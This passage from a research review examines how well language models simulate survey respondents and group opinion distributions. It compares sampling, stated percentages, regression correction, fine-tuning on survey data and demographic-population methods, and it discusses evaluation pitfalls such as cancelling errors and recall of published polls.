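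Their most relevant test for simulating people used recorded conversations in which one participant tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The model played the person being persuaded. At each turn it wrote several possible replies, and a program picked one to continue the conversation. The simulated donations were closer to the real ones than those produced by direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the actual dialogues. Each chosen reply stays in the conversation, so later replies can take it into account, which isn't possible when replies are drawn separately from stated percentages.

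The benefit may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling, which asks for them, with a plain request for many answers in one list. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Coverage measures variety but not whether the frequencies are right, so this result is stronger evidence against using Verbalized Sampling for brainstorming than for surveys. On the OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between Verbalized Sampling and their own request for percentages.

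For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question, and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call. This cut GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Order and phrasing accounted for nearly all the improvement, while changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words did little.

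There is some evidence that shuffling options doesn't lower the error just by spreading answers around without regard to people's views. With varied prompts, the direction of the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans matched Pew's data on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16. For Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers were also slightly closer to the model's own stated percentages than to an even split (distances of 0.29 and 0.36). The method seems useful, but GPT-4o's error was still far above the 0.22 it achieved by stating the percentages.

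### Models trained on human behavior

If post-training narrows a model's answers, training on records of what individual people did might widen them again. *BehaviorBench* tests this idea with economic games and a personality questionnaire. It gets a simulated distribution by prompting a model repeatedly and pooling the answers, and a stated distribution by asking the model a single question about the population.

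Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution of answers than when they simulated answers. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern. When models predicted personality answers from demographic traits, Claude Opus 5 had a Wasserstein distance of 0.73 for simulated answers and 0.36 for stated distributions, while Centaur had 0.43 for simulated answers and 0.78 for stated distributions. Across the benchmark, the standard deviation of Centaur's answers was 93% of that of human answers, compared with between 53% and 70% for the leading general-purpose models.

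The researchers conclude that models trained on behavior tend to reverse the gap, simulating better than they describe, but only Centaur did so on all nine tasks. The three other such models in the comparison did so on three, five and five of the tasks. Centaur's poor descriptions may also reflect a general loss of ability, since it answered only 38% of multiple-choice economics problems correctly. Still, its results show that a language model can produce realistic variation one answer at a time.

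The task may explain some of the narrowness in general-purpose models' answers. A model asked to predict one person's answer does best by choosing the most likely one, and these guesses together vary less than real people's answers. This can't explain the results of the synthetic tests, where the prompt specified how often each answer should appear.

### Has post-training reduced pluralism?

Jang and colleagues' results strongly support Sorensen and colleagues' claim that post-training can reduce distributional pluralism. But post-training doesn't necessarily erase what a model has learned about disagreement. GPT-4o had lost most of its ability to sample, yet its stated percentages were much closer to public opinion than its simulated answers were. Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models only on synthetic targets, so it is harder to say how much knowledge survives. Asking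 both versions of a model to state real opinion shares would give a better answer.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the lost diversity more favorably. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on open-ended questions, including 434 on controversial topics. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4 classify the answers to the controversial ones as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model much more often presented both, and its answers to the same question were more alike. Base model answers that contained something the chat model had left out also tended to be unhelpful. On this account, post-training removes poor answers and combines the good ones into a longer response, replacing distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

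This explanation is convincing for open-ended advice, where one balanced answer usually serves a reader better than a random opinion, but it doesn't carry over to surveys. A model that must choose one letter can't present both sides, and a simulated respondent who always saw both sides would be a poor stand-in for most people. When a prompt asks a model to answer heads half the time, there is also no poor answer to filter out. Lake and colleagues themselves set aside subjective questions about identity, which they say involve a different kind of diversity.

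### Could models be recalling published polls?

Pew's results are public, so a model's training data may include many of the percentages it later states. Its apparent knowledge of a group's opinions would then be partly recalled from news reports and tables, which would help little with a new survey.

Models may describe opinions on polls so well because they recall the results. Their poor performance on the newly collected book ratings fits this explanation, though noise in those ratings could also be the cause. Recall can't explain why sampling fails, since GPT-4o failed at it even when the percentages were in the prompt.

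*BehaviorBench* provides some evidence against the recall explanation. The general-purpose models it tested also described people's behavior in games and answers to personality questions better than they simulated them, and news reports seldom give such results as percentages. The models could still be recalling results, because the personality data are public and researchers have written about these games for decades.

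*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of models' knowledge of population statistics, checks whether models memorized its questions. The paper argues that memorization would produce high scores and low entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It reports no positive correlation between entropy and score in two models and concludes that there is no evidence of memorization. But the pattern it describes would be a negative correlation, so the absence of a positive one is weak evidence against memorization. The check also covers only exact question-and-answer pairs, and a model could learn a poll result from an article that never quotes the question.

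Models can also estimate shares that no one has published. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities, and the averages closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. If opinions work the same way, a model could describe a group without having seen a poll of it, but its percentages would partly reflect how often people write about a view, which can differ from how many hold it. Testing models on polls conducted after their training data ends would separate recall from estimation much better than any of these tests. The accuracy of models' stated percentages on old Pew questions probably overstates their accuracy on new ones.

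## Steering models toward a group's opinions, and checking the result

Naming a group in the prompt is the easiest way to steer a model, but it is unreliable. In the OpinionQA study it moved models only slightly closer to the group's opinions, and in the 2024 benchmark it helped on politics but not on books. Later methods add information from outside the model. They include correcting its estimates with a few survey results, training it on thousands of survey questions, and building a population from public statistics without any opinion data.

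### Correcting estimates with survey results

Kambhatla and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. They pair the model's estimated share for each answer option with the real share, then fit a regression that predicts the real share from the estimate. In their illustration, a model estimates that 60% of people trust doctors "a lot" when the real figure is 25%, and that 20% trust them "some" when the real figure is 50%. On a new question, they use the regression to adjust each share separately, then rescale the results to sum to one.

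The team tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey about science and health. They used OpinionQA's alignment score, on which 100 is a perfect match. The correction raised the score by 16.3 points on average, whereas naming the group had no consistent effect. Most of that gain came from readout methods that had worked badly to begin with, such as asking a model for a single answer five times and counting the results. For the five main models, the correction raised scores from about 65 to 85 with these methods, but only from about 80 to 85 when the models stated percentages.

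The table gives the scores for stated percentages, before and after correction, when the prompt named no group.

| Model | Wellcome | OpinionQA | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 91.7 → 91.7 | 75.2 → 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 → 89.0 | 86.8 → 87.9 | 64.6 → 80.3 |
| Mistral Large | 89.4 → 88.9 | 85.0 → 86.2 | 72.8 → 80.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.8 → 85.1 | 65.4 → 79.9 | 86.6 → 86.5 |
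| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.2 → 87.1 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 74.0 → 77.9 |

In the last column, three models with very different starting scores all ended at exactly 80.3, and their corrected scores also match to the decimal for people with high, middle and low incomes. Most likely, the regression gave no weight to the models' estimates and assigned every option the same share. An equal split can score better than a confident wrong answer, but it contains no information about the group.

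The effect also varied by group. Averaged over the five models, the score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. One would expect this from a single correction fitted to all groups at once, since it helps where the model was far off but makes already good estimates less accurate. Few of the group differences were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples.

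Kambhatla and colleagues found that fitting the regression usually took only one to ten examples, where each example is one group's answers to one question. This small number is less surprising if much of what the regression learns is to flatten the model's estimates.

### Training on survey distributions

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, changed the model itself. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 Pew questions for training, with the answers of 22 groups. Each training example combines a question, a description of a group and the group's real opinion distribution. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real shares and the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters:

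loss = Σ *p*(human) × log(*p*(human) / *p*(model))

The loss is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. It therefore directly penalizes the overconfidence that made raw log-probabilities so inaccurate in the 2024 benchmark.

The team tested four models on OpinionQA questions, which come from Pew surveys left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Compared with the best prompt, fine-tuning cut the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. Uniform guessing scored 0.178, and resampling the human respondents scored 0.031, which is roughly the best any method could reach. Across the four models, the distance fell by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The abstract gives a figure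 of "up to 46%", which is higher than the distances in the paper's main table imply.

Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were not in the training data. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B closed 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the resampling score for age groups, which SubPOP does not include, compared with 46.7% for the groups it was trained on. Age is related to traits that the training did cover, such as ideology, so a group from another country would be a harder test.

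A model could improve in this way by getting better at predicting Americans in general, without using the group named in the prompt. To check, Suh and colleagues asked the trained model for the opinions of people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at a different level. The mismatch was larger when the two levels were further apart, as it is between real groups. The original model didn't show this pattern. This is good evidence of steering, particularly because the training data included only two of the six education levels.

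However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. When prompted, Llama 2 7B barely beat uniform guessing. Claude 3.5, with no opinion data, scored 91.7 on Kambhatla's small OpinionQA test. That corresponds to a distance of about 0.08, slightly lower than any of the fine-tuned models reached. The questions and groups differ, so this doesn't show that Claude was better, but fine-tuning might add much less to a strong model that states percentages than it added to these four.

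More training data would improve the results only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set, and the team estimates that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B's score to 0.07, still more than twice the resampling score.

### Building a population from public statistics

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's opinions without using any survey answers. Their method has five steps:

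1. A language model chooses the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity.
2. A program forms every combination of these traits and estimates its size from public statistics. If half of a country's people are women, 20% are under 30 and 30% are Catholic, young Catholic women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. This assumes that the traits are independent, which they usually aren't.
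3. The program drops impossible groups, and a language model drops implausible ones.
4. For each remaining group, a language model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that such people might have on the question.
5. A model answers the question from each perspective. The program averages the resulting distributions within each group, then across groups.

The team tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA with four open models. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better.

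| Model | Prompt naming the country | Groups weighted by size | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

With equal weights, the error was 11% to 36% lower than with a plain prompt. Equal weighting also did slightly better than weighting by size, even though a country's opinion is by definition the size-weighted average of its groups' opinions. The model's estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave the most influence to the least accurate estimates. Wu and colleagues don't know why larger groups were harder to estimate, and they don't claim that equal weighting is best in general.

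A third scheme gives smaller groups more weight by weighting each group in proportion to one minus its share of the population. It did almost exactly as well as equal weighting, but this adds little evidence because the two schemes are nearly the same. With about 32 groups per question and country, most shares are small, so the weights are almost equal.

Much of the improvement may come from averaging many answers, whatever the personas contain. When the team generated one perspective per group instead of several, the error of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.211 to 0.314 in the countries where they could test this. Using a larger model to write the personas and perspectives didn't help. The researchers read out the answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. If they applied this to the distributions themselves, a 55–45 split would become about 88–12, and averaging over many prompts would make the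 result less lopsided. Asking for percentages, which is usually more accurate for post-trained models, would have been a tougher comparison. The demographic detail does seem to help, since removing it while keeping the varied viewpoints made the results worse in most cases.

### The missing data problem

Simulation is most attractive where surveys are scarce, such as for a new issue or a country that pollsters rarely visit. In those cases, a researcher also lacks the data to fit a regression or train a model. SubPOP's results on new questions and groups make this less of a problem within the United States, but they don't show that the training would transfer to a country with no surveys.

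*Demographic Pluralism* estimates a group's opinions without using opinion data, but checking those estimates still requires it. Wu and colleagues could compare their simulated groups with real respondents in most cases, but not in 17 countries that have no public records of individual answers. The method also depends on public statistics, which are less complete for some countries than for others.

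When survey data do exist, it is unclear how much they help. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on countries' survey results. On questions outside the training data, fine-tuning did clearly better with Mistral 7B (0.217 against 0.292, where lower is better) and worse with the other three models. But with Qwen2.5 7B, the fine-tuned model scored 0.539, much worse than the 0.394 from plain prompting, so the training had probably gone wrong. The comparison is not good evidence against using real opinion data.

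For someone who can afford even a small survey, the best option seems to be asking real people a few of the questions. Their answers to some of these can be used to correct the model, and their answers to the rest give some idea of how wrong it is. Wu and colleagues say that their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected, especially in policy and health.

### Errors that cancel out

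Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. Two groups of equal size disagree about a policy, with 80% of the first and 20% of the second in favor. A model predicts the reverse, 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Overall support is 50% in both the real and the simulated population, so the total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

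Meister and colleagues' benchmark would catch this mistake because it scores each group separately and then averages the errors, giving the reversed model an error of 0.6. But it can't detect the same problem inside a group, such as a model swapping the views of younger and older Democrats. Scores for whole countries are more vulnerable to this problem. In *Demographic Pluralism*, the error for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for the groups within them, so the country figures somewhat understated the error within groups but did not hide a wholesale reversal.

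The distance can also be low when a model leaves out a minority opinion. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, the model omits an opinion held by one person in ten, but the distance is only 0.1.

Wu and Bodhwani sort research by the kind of pluralism it tests and by the people it uses as a reference. They class Meister's paper under both steerable and distributional pluralism, with subgroups as the reference. Only two other works in their survey, OpinionQA and WorldValuesBench, fall into both categories for subgroups. They class SubPOP and Kambhatla's paper as distributional only. *Demographic Pluralism* counts as distributional at the country level because it uses demographic groups to estimate national opinion.

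A model is steerable in their sense only if it moves toward the group's real opinions, rather than just changing its answer. A simple check is to subtract the error when the group is named from the error when it isn't. A negative result means that naming the group moved the model further from the group's opinions, as happened with persona steering on books in the 2024 benchmark.

A model can also score well because a group's answers are easy to match. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a newer model than those in the steering studies, with opinion in 66 countries and regions. The prompt named no country, yet Mongolia was the second-closest match because its answers were spread almost evenly over the options. Any model that spreads its percentages in the same way will look well aligned with such a population, even if it gets the most popular answer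 wrong.

### How good simulations are overall

Comparing every score with that of uniform guessing reduces this problem. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, build the comparison into their measure:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guessing's distance)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and uniform guessing scores 0. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with about 34.5 each, and ten models scored below zero.

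These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Newer models may well do better, since scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated strongly with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But extra reasoning time didn't help much, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with it, scoring 39.5.

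Hu and colleagues tested five leading models on specific groups, and all five did worse than on the general population, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2 points). The usual loss is probably smaller, because they chose questions on which groups differ most. Meister's benchmark has no US groups defined by how religious they are, the kind with the largest loss here.

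SimBench also found that the effect of post-training depends on how much people disagree. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, post-trained versions generally scored higher than base models. The benefit was as much as 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but it shrank as opinion became more divided, and post-training lowered scores on the most divided questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that concentrates a model's answers on a single favored response. That fits the evidence on sampling, but their comparison changes the measurement method as well as the training, because they read log-probabilities from the base models and asked the post-trained models for percentages. A base model whose probabilities are spread out will also do well on divided questions even if it has learned nothing about public opinion, much as a model that hedges matches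 Mongolia.

### Whether the answers fit together

All these scores treat each question separately. A simulation could correctly estimate support for each of two policies and still miss that people who favor one tend to oppose the other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives.

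They calculated each group's average answer to every question that has ordered options, then measured which averages rise and fall together across the groups. If groups that value family more also respect authority more, for example, those two questions are positively correlated. They then compared the full pattern of correlations in the simulated answers with the pattern in the human answers. A score of 1 means the patterns match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random halves of the human respondents, compared with each other, scored 0.999.

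The researchers compared persona steering of Phi-3 Mini, a small model, with OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of that model trained on Reddit posts from each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answer shares for eight of the ten groups. But it scored 0.09 on matching the pattern of correlations between answers, while persona steering scored 0.16. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona steering's score rose to 0.24 and OpinionGPT's fell to about zero. A method can therefore better match the share of people choosing each answer without better matching the relationships between answers.

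Neither result is strong evidence about larger models, and each correlation comes from only ten groups, some of which overlap. The test also can't show whether a simulated person's opinions fit together, because the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one. Williams and colleagues suggest having a model complete a whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in its context. That would test consistency more directly, which matters to anyone who wants to use simulated respondents to study why people hold their views.

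### Describing opinion and acting on it

Even a perfect simulation of people's opinions would not determine how an AI system should behave. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding what a system should do about it. A model that estimates public opinion should keep each view in its real proportion, but a tool for public debate might give more space to neglected arguments, and a policy aimed at fairness might put the worst-served group first.

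*Demographic Pluralism* gives every group the same weight to reduce error, but this is easily confused with a principle of fairness. Equal weighting would be a strange principle of fairness, because the result depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes.
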